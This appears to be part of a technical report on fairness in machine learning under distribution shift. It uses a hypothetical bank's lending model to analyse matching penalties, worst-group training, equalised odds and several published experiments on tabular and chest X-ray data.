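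Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on the Adult census data, where 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. They used adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict a person's sex from the representation and the encoder learns to prevent it. Without adversarial training, the two groups' error rates summed to 0.275 and the parity gap was 0.189. At a penalty weight of 5, the parity gap fell to 0.032, while overall error rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. At a weight of 50, the gap was hardly smaller, at 0.028, but overall error reached 20.1% and the sum of the groups' error rates reached 0.360. The bound explains little of this increase, since it requires a sum of only about 0.17 at that gap. The difference between men's and women's error rates stayed near 0.11 throughout, so matching did not improve accuracy parity.

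### Tests on tabular data

In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of matching with average-loss training. They did 1,800 training runs on five tabular datasets and 60 on two chest X-ray diagnosis tasks. Their matching method, fair normalising flows, models each group's distribution explicitly and learns transformations that bring the distributions together. To check how well the matching worked, they trained separate classifiers, called probes, to predict the group from the representation.

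For the main results, half the positive examples were deleted from the group that had fewer, in both training and test data, to widen the difference in label rates. The table gives the equalised odds gap and the AUROC with matching at its strongest setting. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | Gap, average loss | Gap, marginal | Gap, class-conditional | AUROC, average loss | AUROC, marginal | AUROC, class-conditional |
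|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Dutch census | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| COMPAS | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| X-ray, edema | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| X-ray, cardiomegaly | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

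The Dutch census results show the damage from marginal matching most clearly. The task is to predict who has a high-level occupation, which about 20% of women and 62% of men have in the altered data. Average-loss training gave a parity gap of 0.30 but an equalised odds gap of only 0.05, meaning that error rates were nearly equal for women and men with the same label. Marginal matching cut the parity gap to 0.01, but it raised the equalised odds gap to 0.31 and lowered accuracy from 82% to 64%. With matching, the model's average prediction was 22 percentage points too high for women and 22 points too low for men. Marginal matching still left an equalised odds gap of 0.27 with the original label rates, so deleting records did not create the problem.

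Part of the accuracy loss came from matching more than parity requires. When Parikh and colleagues matched only the Dutch model's final scores instead of the whole representation, AUROC fell to 0.81 rather than 0.71. The parity gap was similar, and the equalised odds gap was 0.26.

The fairness results also depend on the decision threshold. The table uses the threshold that maximises TPR minus FPR on validation data. At the usual threshold of 50%, the Adult model with marginal matching has an equalised odds gap of 0.06 instead of 0.40, because it predicts a high income for so few people that neither group has many positive decisions to compare. On the Dutch data, the harm persists at 50%, with a gap of 0.22 against 0.06 for average-loss training.

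Class-conditional matching lowered the equalised odds gap on four of the five tabular datasets and reduced AUROC by at most 0.03. The exception was Communities and Crime, where the task is to predict which US communities have high violent crime rates and the groups are communities with smaller and larger Black populations. The dataset has only 1,994 records, and Parikh and colleagues attribute the failure to a subgroup with fewer than 80. The gap of 0.28 is a mean over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Dividing people by both group and label leaves fewer records in each cell, a problem the bank would also face.

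The evidence for class-conditional matching is less certain than the table suggests. The appendix lists individual runs, presented as coming from the same models, but their equalised odds gaps on Adult are 0.41 to 0.48, not 0.08. The gaps on the Dutch, Taiwan and COMPAS data are also higher than in the main results. By the appendix figures, class-conditional matching did worse than average-loss training on Adult, slightly worse on the Dutch data, and at best slightly better on Taiwan and COMPAS. The probes also identified the group within each class much more easily in the listed Adult runs, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.83 against 0.55 in the main results, so the listed runs probably come from models with different settings.

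Even when class-conditional matching succeeds, it can hide real differences within a class. Suppose doctors diagnose one group later, so its patients are sicker on average. Matching all patients across the groups then gives a mild case from one group the same representation as a severe case from the other.

### Why partial matching helped on chest X-rays

Marginal matching lowered the equalised odds gap on both X-ray tasks. This is consistent with the theory, which only rules out a gap of zero under exact parity. The average-loss models had sizeable gaps, so matching could reduce them without reaching zero.

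| Matching and strength | Edema, parity gap | Edema, equalised odds gap | Cardiomegaly, parity gap | Cardiomegaly, equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.130 | 0.092 |
| Marginal, 0.05 | 0.132 | 0.088 | 0.104 | 0.070 |
| Marginal, 0.50 | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| Marginal, 0.95 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Class-conditional, 0.50 | 0.092 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.022 |
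| Class-conditional, 0.95 | 0.054 | 0.016 | 0.036 | 0.014 |

In the edema test set, 31% of men's images and 21% of women's are positive. By the formula for approval rates, a classifier that satisfies equalised odds and has a TPR 0.5 above its FPR would have a parity gap of about $0.10\times0.5=0.05$. The average-loss model's gap was nearly three times that and larger than the difference in label rates, so the model exaggerated the difference between the sexes. Marginal matching at medium strength removed most of the excess and did about as well on equalised odds as the best class-conditional model. At full strength, it reduced the parity gap to well below 0.05, but the equalised odds gap rose again.

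COMPAS may be a similar case, since its parity gap was 0.21 under average-loss training, about twice the gap under class-conditional matching. But Adult's gap was also more than twice as large under average-loss training, and marginal matching made equalised odds worse there. So an exaggerated parity gap does not guarantee that marginal matching will help.

The bank would have trouble finding the medium setting because it can observe only the parity gap, which keeps shrinking as the strength increases. Parikh and colleagues could see that 0.50 beat 0.95 because they had the test labels.

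None of the X-ray models achieved exact matching. Probes identified the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.98 before matching and 0.60 to 0.65 at the highest matching strength. With adversarial training, the probes' AUROC was still about 0.95, yet the equalised odds gap fell below 0.04 on both tasks. Parikh and colleagues suspect that many reported successes of matching also occur because the method, without removing group information, acts as a mild regulariser that discourages the model from relying on that information more than necessary.

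### When the groups' label rates change

The two kinds of matching also behave differently after deployment. Suppose half of each group would repay, and the bank's model approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. It therefore approves 50% of each group and satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds. A recession then lowers group 1's repayment rate to 30% but does not change what its repayers and defaulters look like. The model still approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, so equalised odds still holds. But its approval rate in group 1 falls to $0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2=38\%$, while group 2's stays at 50%, which creates a demographic parity gap of 0.12.

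A change in the label rate has the same effect on the representation. A group's overall distribution of $Z$ is a mixture of its repayers' and defaulters' distributions, and the change alters the proportions of the mixture but not its two components. Class-conditional matching therefore still holds, but marginal matching generally does not.

Parikh and colleagues checked this by training models on data with equal label rates and testing them as the rates diverged. The parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19 with marginal matching and from 0.01 to 0.32 with class-conditional matching. Class-conditional matching did keep the equalised odds gap low, at 0.05 before the shift and 0.03 after.

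Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, use the same assumption, $P_T(X\mid Y,A)=P_S(X\mid Y,A)$, to repair demographic parity without target labels. Their method begins by estimating each group's new label rate. Because TPR and FPR carry over from the source data, the approval rate reveals the label rate:

$$\pi_a=\frac{P_T(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)-\mathrm{FPR}_a}{\mathrm{TPR}_a-\mathrm{FPR}_a}.$$

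In the example, the bank observes an approval rate of 38% in group 1 and calculates a repayment rate of $(0.38-0.20)/0.60=30\%$. The method then adjusts each predicted probability to the new label rate. If a member of group 1 had a 70% chance of repaying when half the group repaid, the adjusted chance is 50%. Finally, it sets a separate threshold for each group so that both have the same approval rate, and picks the shared rate with the lowest estimated error.

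On Adult, with label rates changed by resampling, the method cut the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013 and accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. On synthetic data, it widened the equalised-odds gap, which Asiaee and Aryan calculate as the sum of the TPR and FPR differences, from 0.029 to about 0.15. Estimating the label rates contributed little to parity. The full method reduced the parity gap on the synthetic data from 0.106 to 0.020, while setting thresholds to equalise approval rates, without any estimate, reduced it to 0.023. The estimates are more useful for predicting the error rate on unlabelled data. Each applicant's group must be known at the time of the decision, and in the synthetic tests the method required roughly 500 unlabelled target records per group to bring the parity gap below 0.05.

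The assumption holds in the recession but not under the covariate shift caused by the bank's online service. When well-paid members of group 1 start to apply, the group's repayers become better paid on average, so equalised odds on the old records no longer guarantees equalised odds on the new ones.

### When matching can help

Matching discards information, so with plenty of data it can improve accuracy only if that information would mislead the model later. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove a formal version of this in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. They divide each input into features caused by the condition to be predicted and features caused by group membership. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion and the surrounding pigmentation.

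Matching is "effective" if it removes group information that ordinary training would have used, and "harmless" if it loses nothing relevant to the test labels. A well-trained skin-lesion model uses pigmentation only if it helps predict the training labels once the lesion is known. Effective matching therefore requires that pigmentation helps in the training data, while harmless matching requires that it does not help in the test data. If the two datasets have the same distribution, matching cannot be both effective and harmless. This is not an objection to matching for someone who wants demographic parity for its own sake and accepts the loss of accuracy.

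Jones and colleagues then ran 660 training runs on five collections of medical images. When the training and test data came from the same distribution, adversarial matching left each group's accuracy about the same or lowered it. To create a shift, they altered one group's positive cases in the training data and tested on unaltered images. They blurred half of those cases, deleted half, or labelled half as negative. Matching raised that group's accuracy only after the blurring, and only where a model could easily tell the groups apart. Where the groups were hard to tell apart, matching substantially lowered accuracy for both. A class-conditional method showed the same pattern.

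These experiments matched the groups in the training data, whereas the bank would match them among its new applicants. The shift in the experiments was also different, because a bias disappeared, while the bank's shift brings in people it has rarely seen. The experiments therefore give more reason to be cautious about matching in general than to predict what would happen at the bank.

Matching the groups' representations may still help when data are scarce. Jones and colleagues note that a model trained on too few records may rely on group information that has no predictive value, and that matching could then help as a regulariser. They doubt that this matters for large models trained on large datasets, but the bank has few records for part of group 1.

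Some evidence also links group information in a representation to unfairness. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) examined the correlation between how well a probe could recover demographic attributes from medical-imaging models and how unequal the models' error rates were. It also cautions that a model may encode an attribute without using it.

Removing the information need not ruin predictions either. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), adversarial training reduced a probe's AUROC for the protected attribute to 0.542, close to chance, while the labels remained predictable. But that probe was linear, and in one of Parikh and colleagues' X-ray experiments, nonlinear probes could still predict the patient's sex, with AUROCs above 0.8, from representations where linear probes failed.

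For the bank, the main advantage of marginal matching is that it needs no target labels, whereas class-conditional matching would require the bank to know or guess which new applicants will repay. Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer marginal matching to class-conditional matching in general, but they say it might still be useful when the target data are unlabelled.

One way to guess is self-training, which uses the model's own predictions as provisional labels. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) adds a requirement that predictions stay the same when the input is slightly transformed, and proves an upper bound on the equalised odds gap. The bound depends on the combination of group and label with the least consistent predictions. It assumes that people in the same group with the same label come from the same underlying distribution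 in both populations, so it would not cover the bank's new applicants either.

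## Why the two terms can fail together when one group shifts

Under asymmetric covariate shift, group 1's new members differ from almost all of its old ones. The head is trained only on old applicants, and the matching penalty positions only new ones. The penalty can therefore place these new members where the head has learned almost nothing about people like them.

### Matching onto the wrong labels

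Havaldar and colleagues argue that the matching penalty can lead the head to apply the wrong group's rule. Group 0's applicants are alike before and after the shift, so the encoder puts its old and new members in the same region of the representation. The penalty then moves group 1's new members into that region too. Group 1's old members have different inputs and may land elsewhere, because the penalty applies only to the target data. If they do, nearly all the labelled records in the region come from group 0, so the head learns group 0's rule there and applies it to group 1's new members.

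The paper makes this argument against average source loss plus matching, and uses it to motivate its own method, which adds a weighted entropy term. It offers an experiment, but no argument, against a robust source loss plus matching. A robust loss could in principle avoid the problem by giving more weight to the few old records that resemble group 1's new members.

The argument is also incomplete, because using group 0's labels for group 1 does harm only if the encoder puts people with different outcomes in the same place. If it puts well-paid group 1 borrowers who repay near group 0 borrowers who repay, the head predicts correctly for people who barely appear in its training data, which is what the bank wants.

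Havaldar and colleagues found in experiments that shifting one group instead of both lowered every method's error but worsened equalised odds. This fits the argument, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Any model does worse on people who differ from its training data, and here all such people belong to one group.

### The accuracy-parity bound

A theorem of Zhao and Gordon helps to locate the problem. Write $e_0$ and $e_1$ for the two groups' error rates, and $h_a^*$ for the best possible decision rule for group $a$, given the representation $Z$. Then

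$$|e_0-e_1|\;\le\;(n_0+n_1)\;+\;d_{TV}\;+\;\min_{a}\;P\big(h_0^*(Z)\neq h_1^*(Z)\mid A=a\big).$$

The noise $n_a$ is the error rate that remains in group $a$ under its own best rule. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that fall in any region of the representation. The last term is the share of people for whom the two groups' best rules disagree, measured in the group where that share is smaller.

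The proof uses only the triangle inequality. Scoring a classifier $h$ against the group's best rule instead of the true labels changes its measured error by at most $n_a$. Let $\varepsilon_a(h,h')$ be the share of group $a$ on which two rules disagree. Getting from $\varepsilon_0(h,h_0^*)$ to $\varepsilon_1(h,h_1^*)$ takes two steps. Replacing $h_0^*$ with $h_1^*$ within group 0 changes the share by at most $\varepsilon_0(h_0^*,h_1^*)$. Moving from group 0 to group 1 with both rules fixed changes it by at most $d_{TV}$, because this compares the size of the same region in the two groups. Repeating the argument with the groups swapped gives the minimum.

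Zhao and Gordon read the theorem as support for matching the groups' representations, which brings the error rates together if there is little noise and the groups' best rules agree. Havaldar and colleagues apply it to asymmetric shift and reach the opposite conclusion. Perfect matching on the target data sets $d_{TV}$ to zero, but the head has learned $h_0^*$ from group 0's labels. Group 0's error is then small, and group 1's is roughly the share of its members for whom $h_0^*$ and $h_1^*$ disagree. The matching penalty does not reduce this disagreement, which is the last term of the bound.

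They state without proof that this term is large, but it can be zero. Its size depends on how the encoder pairs members of group 1 with members of group 0. The bound is also loose when outcomes are hard to predict. If the best rule for each group is wrong for a quarter of its members, the bound allows a gap of 50 percentage points even when the representations match and the rules agree.

### A worked example

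The following example is original to this report and has six kinds of applicant. Everyone of the same kind has the same outcome. The new cells $a^-$ and $a^+$ are the well-paid members of group 1.

| Cell | Group | Outcome | Source records | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b^-$ | 0 | Defaults | 450 | 25% |
| $b^+$ | 0 | Repays | 450 | 25% |
| Old, − | 1 | Defaults | 49 | 0% |
| Old, + | 1 | Repays | 49 | 0% |
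| $a^-$ | 1 | Defaults | 1 | 25% |
| $a^+$ | 1 | Repays | 1 | 25% |

Suppose the encoder puts group 1's old defaulters in the same place as $b^-$ and its old repayers in the same place as $b^+$, and the head refuses everyone at $b^-$ and approves everyone at $b^+$. The encoder can match the new applicants in two ways. The right mapping sends $a^-$ to $b^-$ and $a^+$ to $b^+$, and the reversed mapping swaps the two destinations. Both mappings put half of each group's new applicants in each place, so the Wasserstein distance is zero either way.

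The right mapping makes no mistakes, while the reversed mapping misclassifies everyone in target group 1 and no one in group 0. Under the reversed mapping, the bank still approves half of each group, so the demographic parity gap, the only one of the three measures it can compute, is zero. The equalised odds gap and the gap in error rates are both 1, the maximum. In the accuracy-parity bound, the noise and the distance are zero and the last term is 1. Half of each group repays, so differing label rates do not explain this result.

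Only the source loss could keep training from learning the reversed mapping. That mapping misclassifies two source records, one in $a^-$ and one in $a^+$, so its source loss depends on how much weight those records get.

| Weighting | Weight on each new-cell record, relative to average loss | Error under the reversed mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 0.2% |
| RGD, $\tau=1$ | 1.65 | 0.33% |
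| Worst group (group DRO) | 10 | 2% |
| True target | 250 | 50% |

Two errors in 1,000 records add 0.2% to the average loss. RGD gives the two misclassified records its maximum weight of 1.65 and the other 998 a weight of about 1, so the errors add $3.30/1{,}001.3=0.33\%$ to the weighted loss. At its most extreme, group DRO gives group 0 no weight, so two errors among group 1's 100 records add 2%. Each new cell makes up 25% of applicants in the target but 0.1% of the source, so each record in these cells would need a weight of 250 to match the target.

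A KL ball without clipping could reach that weight. The divergence of this target from the source is $\tfrac12\ln 250+\tfrac12\ln 0.556=2.47$, so a ball with that radius includes the target. But the ball also includes every subgroup that makes up at least 8.5% of the source. If a tenth of the old outcomes were unpredictable, as they easily might be in lending, both mappings would have a worst-case error rate of 100%, and the robust objective could no longer distinguish them by error rate.

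The bank can calculate the weight of 250 from the unlabelled applications rather than guess it. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) similarly distinguishes between targets with uncertain group proportions, which suit DRO, and targets with known proportions, which suit re-weighting. But importance weighting would put half of the total weight on two records. The 1,000 weighted records would have an effective sample size of about eight by the usual formula, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$.

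The weights also have to be computed from the inputs $X$, not from the representation $Z$. Under the reversed mapping, each of the two places holds half the source records and half the target records, so a density ratio computed from $Z$ equals 1 everywhere and corrects nothing. But the relationship between place and repayment has changed. At the place where the head approves people, 49 of group 1's 50 source records are repayers, but all of its new applicants are defaulters. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) explain in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that, in general, covariate shift can hold for the inputs and fail for the representation. An encoder that merges different kinds of people averages over them, and the mix changes between source and target, a problem that only an invertible encoder rules out.

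### Without the two records

Deleting the two records from the new cells leaves only source records that have the same loss under both mappings. Average loss, RGD, group DRO and a KL ball of any radius all re-weight those records, so each gives the right mapping and the reversed one the same loss. Both mappings reach the minimum of the simple combination, with zero source error and zero distance.

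Earlier work on domain adaptation found the same ambiguity when matching a source population to a target population. Johansson and colleagues take points in a square centered at the origin, with label 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. The source occupies the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the target occupies the other two. The encoder can keep only one coordinate. In the source, the two coordinates always have opposite signs, so either one predicts the label perfectly. Each coordinate also has the same distribution in the source and the target. But in the target the two coordinates have the same sign, so the rule learned from the horizontal coordinate mislabels every point, while the rule learned from the vertical coordinate is always right.

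Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) built an example even closer to the bank's in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. The source points are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and those above −½ have label 1. The target points are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and those below 1½ have label 1. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" classifies every point in both populations correctly. An encoder that adds 1 to the source points and subtracts 1 from the target points makes the two distributions identical, but it maps the points labeled 1 in each population onto the points labeled 0 in the other. The source and target errors of any classifier built on that representation add up to 100%, so reducing the source error raises the target error by the same amount.

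Both examples apply to the bank if group 0 is treated as the labelled population and group 1's new members as the unlabelled one. A perfect encoder was available in each example, so the failure does not require a bad set of encoders. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives another such example, in which matching does worse than random guessing on a problem where ordinary source training generalises well.

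Johansson and colleagues conclude that no method can resolve their example without a further assumption, because the data fit both answers equally well. A Wasserstein ball in the input space provides such an assumption if records keep their labels when they move, because it then favours the mapping that agrees with the nearest old records.

### How much the two records can do

With the two records in place, the right mapping has zero source error and zero distance, and the reversed mapping does not. Perfect optimisation therefore picks the right mapping as long as both records have some weight, as they do under plain average loss. The example shows how little the objective changes when all of group 1's new members are misclassified, not that the simple combination has the wrong minimum.

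The best head for the reversed mapping predicts repayment with probability 99.8% at one place and 0.2% at the other, and its average cross-entropy loss is 0.014. For comparison, a model that correctly predicts someone's outcome with 80% confidence has a loss of 0.22 on that person. A weight penalty or early stopping could easily hide a difference of 0.014.

Training in small batches makes this worse. If the bank draws batches of 32, the size Havaldar and colleagues used for most of their models, about 94% of batches contain neither of the two records. RGD re-weights records only within a batch, so it can't re-weight either record in those steps.

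The bank also cannot rely on two records when outcomes are noisy. If only 80% of the people in $a^+$ repay and only 80% of those in $a^-$ default, the two records support the right mapping with probability 64%. With probability 32%, exactly one is misleading, and both mappings make the same number of errors. With probability 4%, both are misleading, and a robust loss that gives them more weight makes the model more likely to learn the wrong mapping.

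The matching penalty can also reinforce an ordering that is already wrong. In the earlier transport example, group 0 was at 0 and 2 and group 1 was at 3 and 5. Suppose the people at 0 and 5 default and those at 2 and 3 repay. The optimal plan sends 3 to 0 and 5 to 2. If training could move each person freely, it would follow that plan and move group 1's repayer to the same point as group 0's defaulter. The penalty keeps whatever order the encoder starts with, and for group 1's new members that order comes from very few labels.

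How often this happens in practice has to be measured. If income, savings and job history predict repayment in much the same way for both groups, an encoder trained on the old records will probably start with the right order, and matching may then do no harm.

### Worst-group loss and parity are different goals

The two terms can also conflict when nothing has shifted. Suppose one model has error rates of 5% in group 0 and 15% in group 1, and another has 16% in both. The first model does better on a worst-group objective, because its highest group error rate is 15% rather than 16%. The second does better on accuracy parity, although its error rate is higher in both groups.

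Levelling down means making groups equal by making some people worse off. According to *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), it follows from the usual approach of maximising accuracy while enforcing equality, because degrading the better-served group is often the most accurate way to satisfy the fairness measure. The paper describes two broad cases in which levelling down need not occur: when model selection fails, and when the model is not expressive enough to treat the groups differently.

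Demographic parity conflicts with worst-group loss more directly. When repayment rates differ between groups, the error-sum bound implies that exact parity forces a minimum error rate on at least one group, even if the bank knows in advance who will repay. The penalty therefore puts a lower bound on the worst-group loss that group DRO tries to minimise, and more data does not remove it.

*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) examines the best available trade-offs between a decision-maker's utility and various group fairness measures. The optimal rules always apply a threshold to each person's probability of success, with a separate threshold for each group. For some fairness measures, the threshold is an upper limit, so a bank would approve the applicants in a group who are less likely to repay and refuse those who are more likely to.

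### Leaving the Pareto front of group losses

The Pareto front in the first section compared error with unfairness, but a Pareto front can also treat each group's loss as a separate objective. A model is on this second front if no other model lowers one group's loss without raising another's. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, tested whether fairness penalties keep models on it.

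One study trained logistic regressions to predict employment on three samples of US census data, with men and women as the groups. It added a penalty for individual unfairness, which means treating similar people differently. As the penalty's weight varied, the models moved well away from the front in all three samples.

The mathematics makes this unsurprising. Let $F_0$ and $F_1$ be the group losses and $w$ the model's parameters. At a smooth point on the front, some non-negative weights, not both zero, satisfy

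$$\lambda_0\nabla F_0(w)+\lambda_1\nabla F_1(w)=0,$$

so that any small step that helps one group hurts the other or leaves it unchanged. Training with a penalty $\mathrm{Fair}(w)$ of weight $\mu$ stops instead where

$$p_0\nabla F_0(w)+p_1\nabla F_1(w)+\mu\nabla \mathrm{Fair}(w)=0,$$

with $p_0$ and $p_1$ the groups' shares of the data. Both conditions can hold together only if the penalty's gradient lies in the span of the group gradients, which would be a coincidence in a model with dozens of parameters. The same reasoning applies to a matching penalty on an encoder, although Tanji and colleagues did not test one.

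Minimax training, which minimises the worst group's loss as group DRO does, stays on the Pareto front when the losses are strictly convex, as in the regularised logistic regressions of Tanji and colleagues. They state this for all convex losses, which is slightly too broad. If some parameter affects only the better-off group, that group's loss can rise without changing the maximum, so a minimax solution may be needlessly bad for it. The result does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

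The front contains many models, so a model can be on it and still be unfair. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, show that group DRO picks the point that is best for the group with the highest loss, while other worst-case criteria pick other points. They predicted income from age for white and non-white workers in North Dakota and measured how much of the achievable improvement over a simple average each group received. Minimising the worst group's regret (its loss beyond the best possible for that group) gave non-white workers 82% of their achievable improvement but white workers −74%, which is worse than using the average. Maximising the smaller of the two percentages gave both groups 57%.

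Tanji and colleagues propose a method called BADR, which searches the front for the model that does best on a chosen fairness metric:

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\mathrm{Fair}(w_\lambda)\quad\text{where}\quad w_\lambda=\arg\min_w\sum_a\lambda_aF_a(w).$$

The inner problem trains a model with fixed group weights, which keeps it on the front, and the outer problem adjusts those weights to reduce unfairness. This method was compared with four other ways of choosing the weights, using 102 census datasets, each split at random into training and test data.

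| Method | Test accuracy | Individual unfairness on test data |
|---|---|---|
| BADR | 76.3% | 0.295 |
| Train on one group, keep the fairer model | 75.9% | 0.318 |
| Minimax | 76.3% | 0.337 |
| Equal weight for each group | 76.4% | 0.343 |
| Weight inversely proportional to group size | 76.3% | 0.347 |

BADR's lead is expected because it optimises the metric in the table. The more informative result is that minimax reduced unfairness by only 2% compared with equal weights and scored worse than a model that ignored one group altogether. The standard deviations of about 0.10 reflect variation between datasets, so they don't show how consistently one method beat another on the same data.

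Minimax did better in a separate comparison on six fairness metrics. On the training data, it came close to BADR and generally beat equal weights. On the test data, however, it more often produced models that were very unfair by demographic parity and equal opportunity, which compares only true-positive rates. Protecting the worst-off group may therefore improve a given fairness metric, but the objective does not control that metric.

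BADR would not solve the bank's problem with group 1 either. It reweights only whole groups, so even if it put all the weight on group 1, the two well-paid members in the worked example would get 2% of it.

Other evidence on worst-group training is similarly mixed. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that training for worst-case performance does not necessarily improve parity, although it also improved equalised odds in some experiments. The effect also depends on how people are divided into subgroups. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), which covers image and text data, group DRO made models fairer with some divisions, but with others it lowered the worst group's accuracy and widened the gap between the best- and worst-served groups.

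## The experiment that tested the combination directly

Havaldar and colleagues trained the simple combination on four small datasets, with RGD as the robust loss, and found a worse trade-off between error and equalised odds than with their own method. They conclude that adding a matching penalty to a leading robust method "does not suffice to achieve fairness under shift". An earlier version, *Improving Fairness-Accuracy tradeoff with few Test Samples under Covariate Shift*, appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023, and the 2024 AAAI paper makes the claim about RGD in full.

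Their own method also uses the matching penalty, but it uses the average source loss plus weighted entropy instead of a robust loss. The entropy term penalises uncertain predictions on target inputs, most strongly where source data are scarce.

### Four datasets and an artificial shift

| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Records | Features | Training records (about) | Target records (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
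| Adult | Income over $50,000 | Men and women | 2,213 | 97 | 1,110 | 890 |
| Arrhythmia | Irregular heartbeat | Men and women | 452 | 279 | 230 | 180 |
| Communities and Crime | High rate of violent crime | Majority-white and other communities | 2,185 | 122 | 1,090 | 870 |
| Drug | Type of drug consumer | Race | 1,885 | 11 | 940 | 750 |

The version of Adult is a small extract from a census dataset of about 49,000 records. Arrhythmia has more features than training records.

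None of these datasets comes with a source and a target population, so Havaldar and colleagues made them by splitting each dataset unevenly. They standardised the numerical features and found the first principal component, the direction in which the records vary most. Each record $i$ has a position $c_i$ along that direction, and its chance of being drawn for the target is proportional to

$$e^{\gamma(c_i-b)},$$

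where $b$ is the 60th percentile of the positions. The constant $b$ cancels when the weights are normalised, so only $\gamma$ affects the split. At $\gamma=0$ the split is random. The main experiments use $\gamma=10$. The researchers drew 40% of the records for the target and divided the rest into training and validation sets, for a ratio of 5:1:4.

The draw depends only on the inputs, so covariate shift holds exactly. Real data rarely offer that guarantee.

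Taken literally, the formula separates the two populations almost completely at $\gamma=10$, which Havaldar and colleagues call a medium shift. Two records one unit apart along the component differ in weight by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. In a draw without replacement, a record of weight $w$ ends up in the target with probability of roughly $1-e^{-tw}$ for a constant $t$. This probability rises from 10% to 90% as $tw$ goes from 0.105 to 2.30, a stretch of only $\ln(2.30/0.105)/10=0.31$ units along the component. Nearly all records below that stretch are in the source, and nearly all above it are in the target. The component has a standard deviation of at least 1, because the direction of greatest variation must vary at least as much as any single standardised feature. If the positions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, only about 12% of records lie in the stretch.

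A split this sharp would handicap any method that only re-weights source records, since few source records resemble the target. The task would still be possible, because a rule learned on one side of the cut can hold on the other. The code may also rescale the component in a way the paper does not describe. Adversarial debiasing, one of the other methods in the comparison, got worse on Adult between $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=10$ and worse again at $\gamma=20$, which would be surprising if the populations were already separated at $\gamma=10$.

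To create asymmetric covariate shift, the researchers applied the same procedure to one group and split the other at random, then swapped the groups and repeated the experiment. The shifted group's source records come mostly from one end of the component, as in the bank's case. But the procedure does not make that group scarce, whereas the bank has only a handful of old records from well-paid members of group 1.

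Havaldar and colleagues ran each method 50 times and measured its average error and equalised odds gap on the target. The methods that use target data had access to the 50 unlabelled target records.

### How the combination enters the comparison

Havaldar and colleagues put RGD's loss in place of the target loss in the ideal objective. They plotted the combination's error and equalised odds gap alongside those of their own method and seven others:

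- A plain network trained on the average source loss, with no correction for fairness or shift.
- Adversarial debiasing, which matches the groups' representations by adversarial training.
- Robust Fair, which seeks a classifier that stays fair under any re-weighting of the source records.
- Robust Shift Fair, the game between predictor and adversary that Rezaei and colleagues proposed.
- Z-score adaptation, which recomputes the network's normalising constants from the unlabelled target records.
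- KLIEP and LSIF, two ways of estimating the density ratio of target to source. Each uses its estimate for importance weighting and adds the matching penalty.

KLIEP and LSIF are close relatives of the simple combination, since all three add matching to a re-weighted source loss.

The AAAI paper by Havaldar and colleagues reports the results for RGD only as unlabelled points on scatter plots, for both kinds of shift. No table gives a number for RGD on any of the four datasets, and the discussion of results does not mention it. Small differences are also hard to see on the plots, such as two or three percentage points on the main plot for Adult, where the error axis has marks at 20%, 40% and 60% to make room for the worst methods. The paper therefore ranks the combination below the weighted-entropy method but does not show how far below, or how the combination compares with the plain network.

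### Results for the other methods

The weighted-entropy method had these results when both groups shifted, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Dataset | Error, % | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14.8 (1.3) | 0.075 (0.030) |
| Arrhythmia | 29.7 (3.5) | 0.077 (0.036) |
| Communities and Crime | 34.5 (3.7) | 0.328 (0.073) |
| Drug | 32.9 (0.14) | 0.002 (0.004) |

On Adult, the weighted-entropy method had the lowest error, and the plain network and Robust Fair came closest. On Arrhythmia, its gap was about 30% smaller than the next best, but its error was slightly higher than the plain network's. On Communities and Crime, it had the smallest gap, while Robust Fair had slightly lower error. Havaldar and colleagues describe the method's gap there as very low, but 0.33 is large by ordinary standards.

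Robust Shift Fair did worse on all four datasets. Havaldar and colleagues blame its need to estimate the source and target densities, which is hard with so many features and only 50 target records. Z-score adaptation did well on Drug but had higher error than random guessing on Adult and on Communities and Crime.

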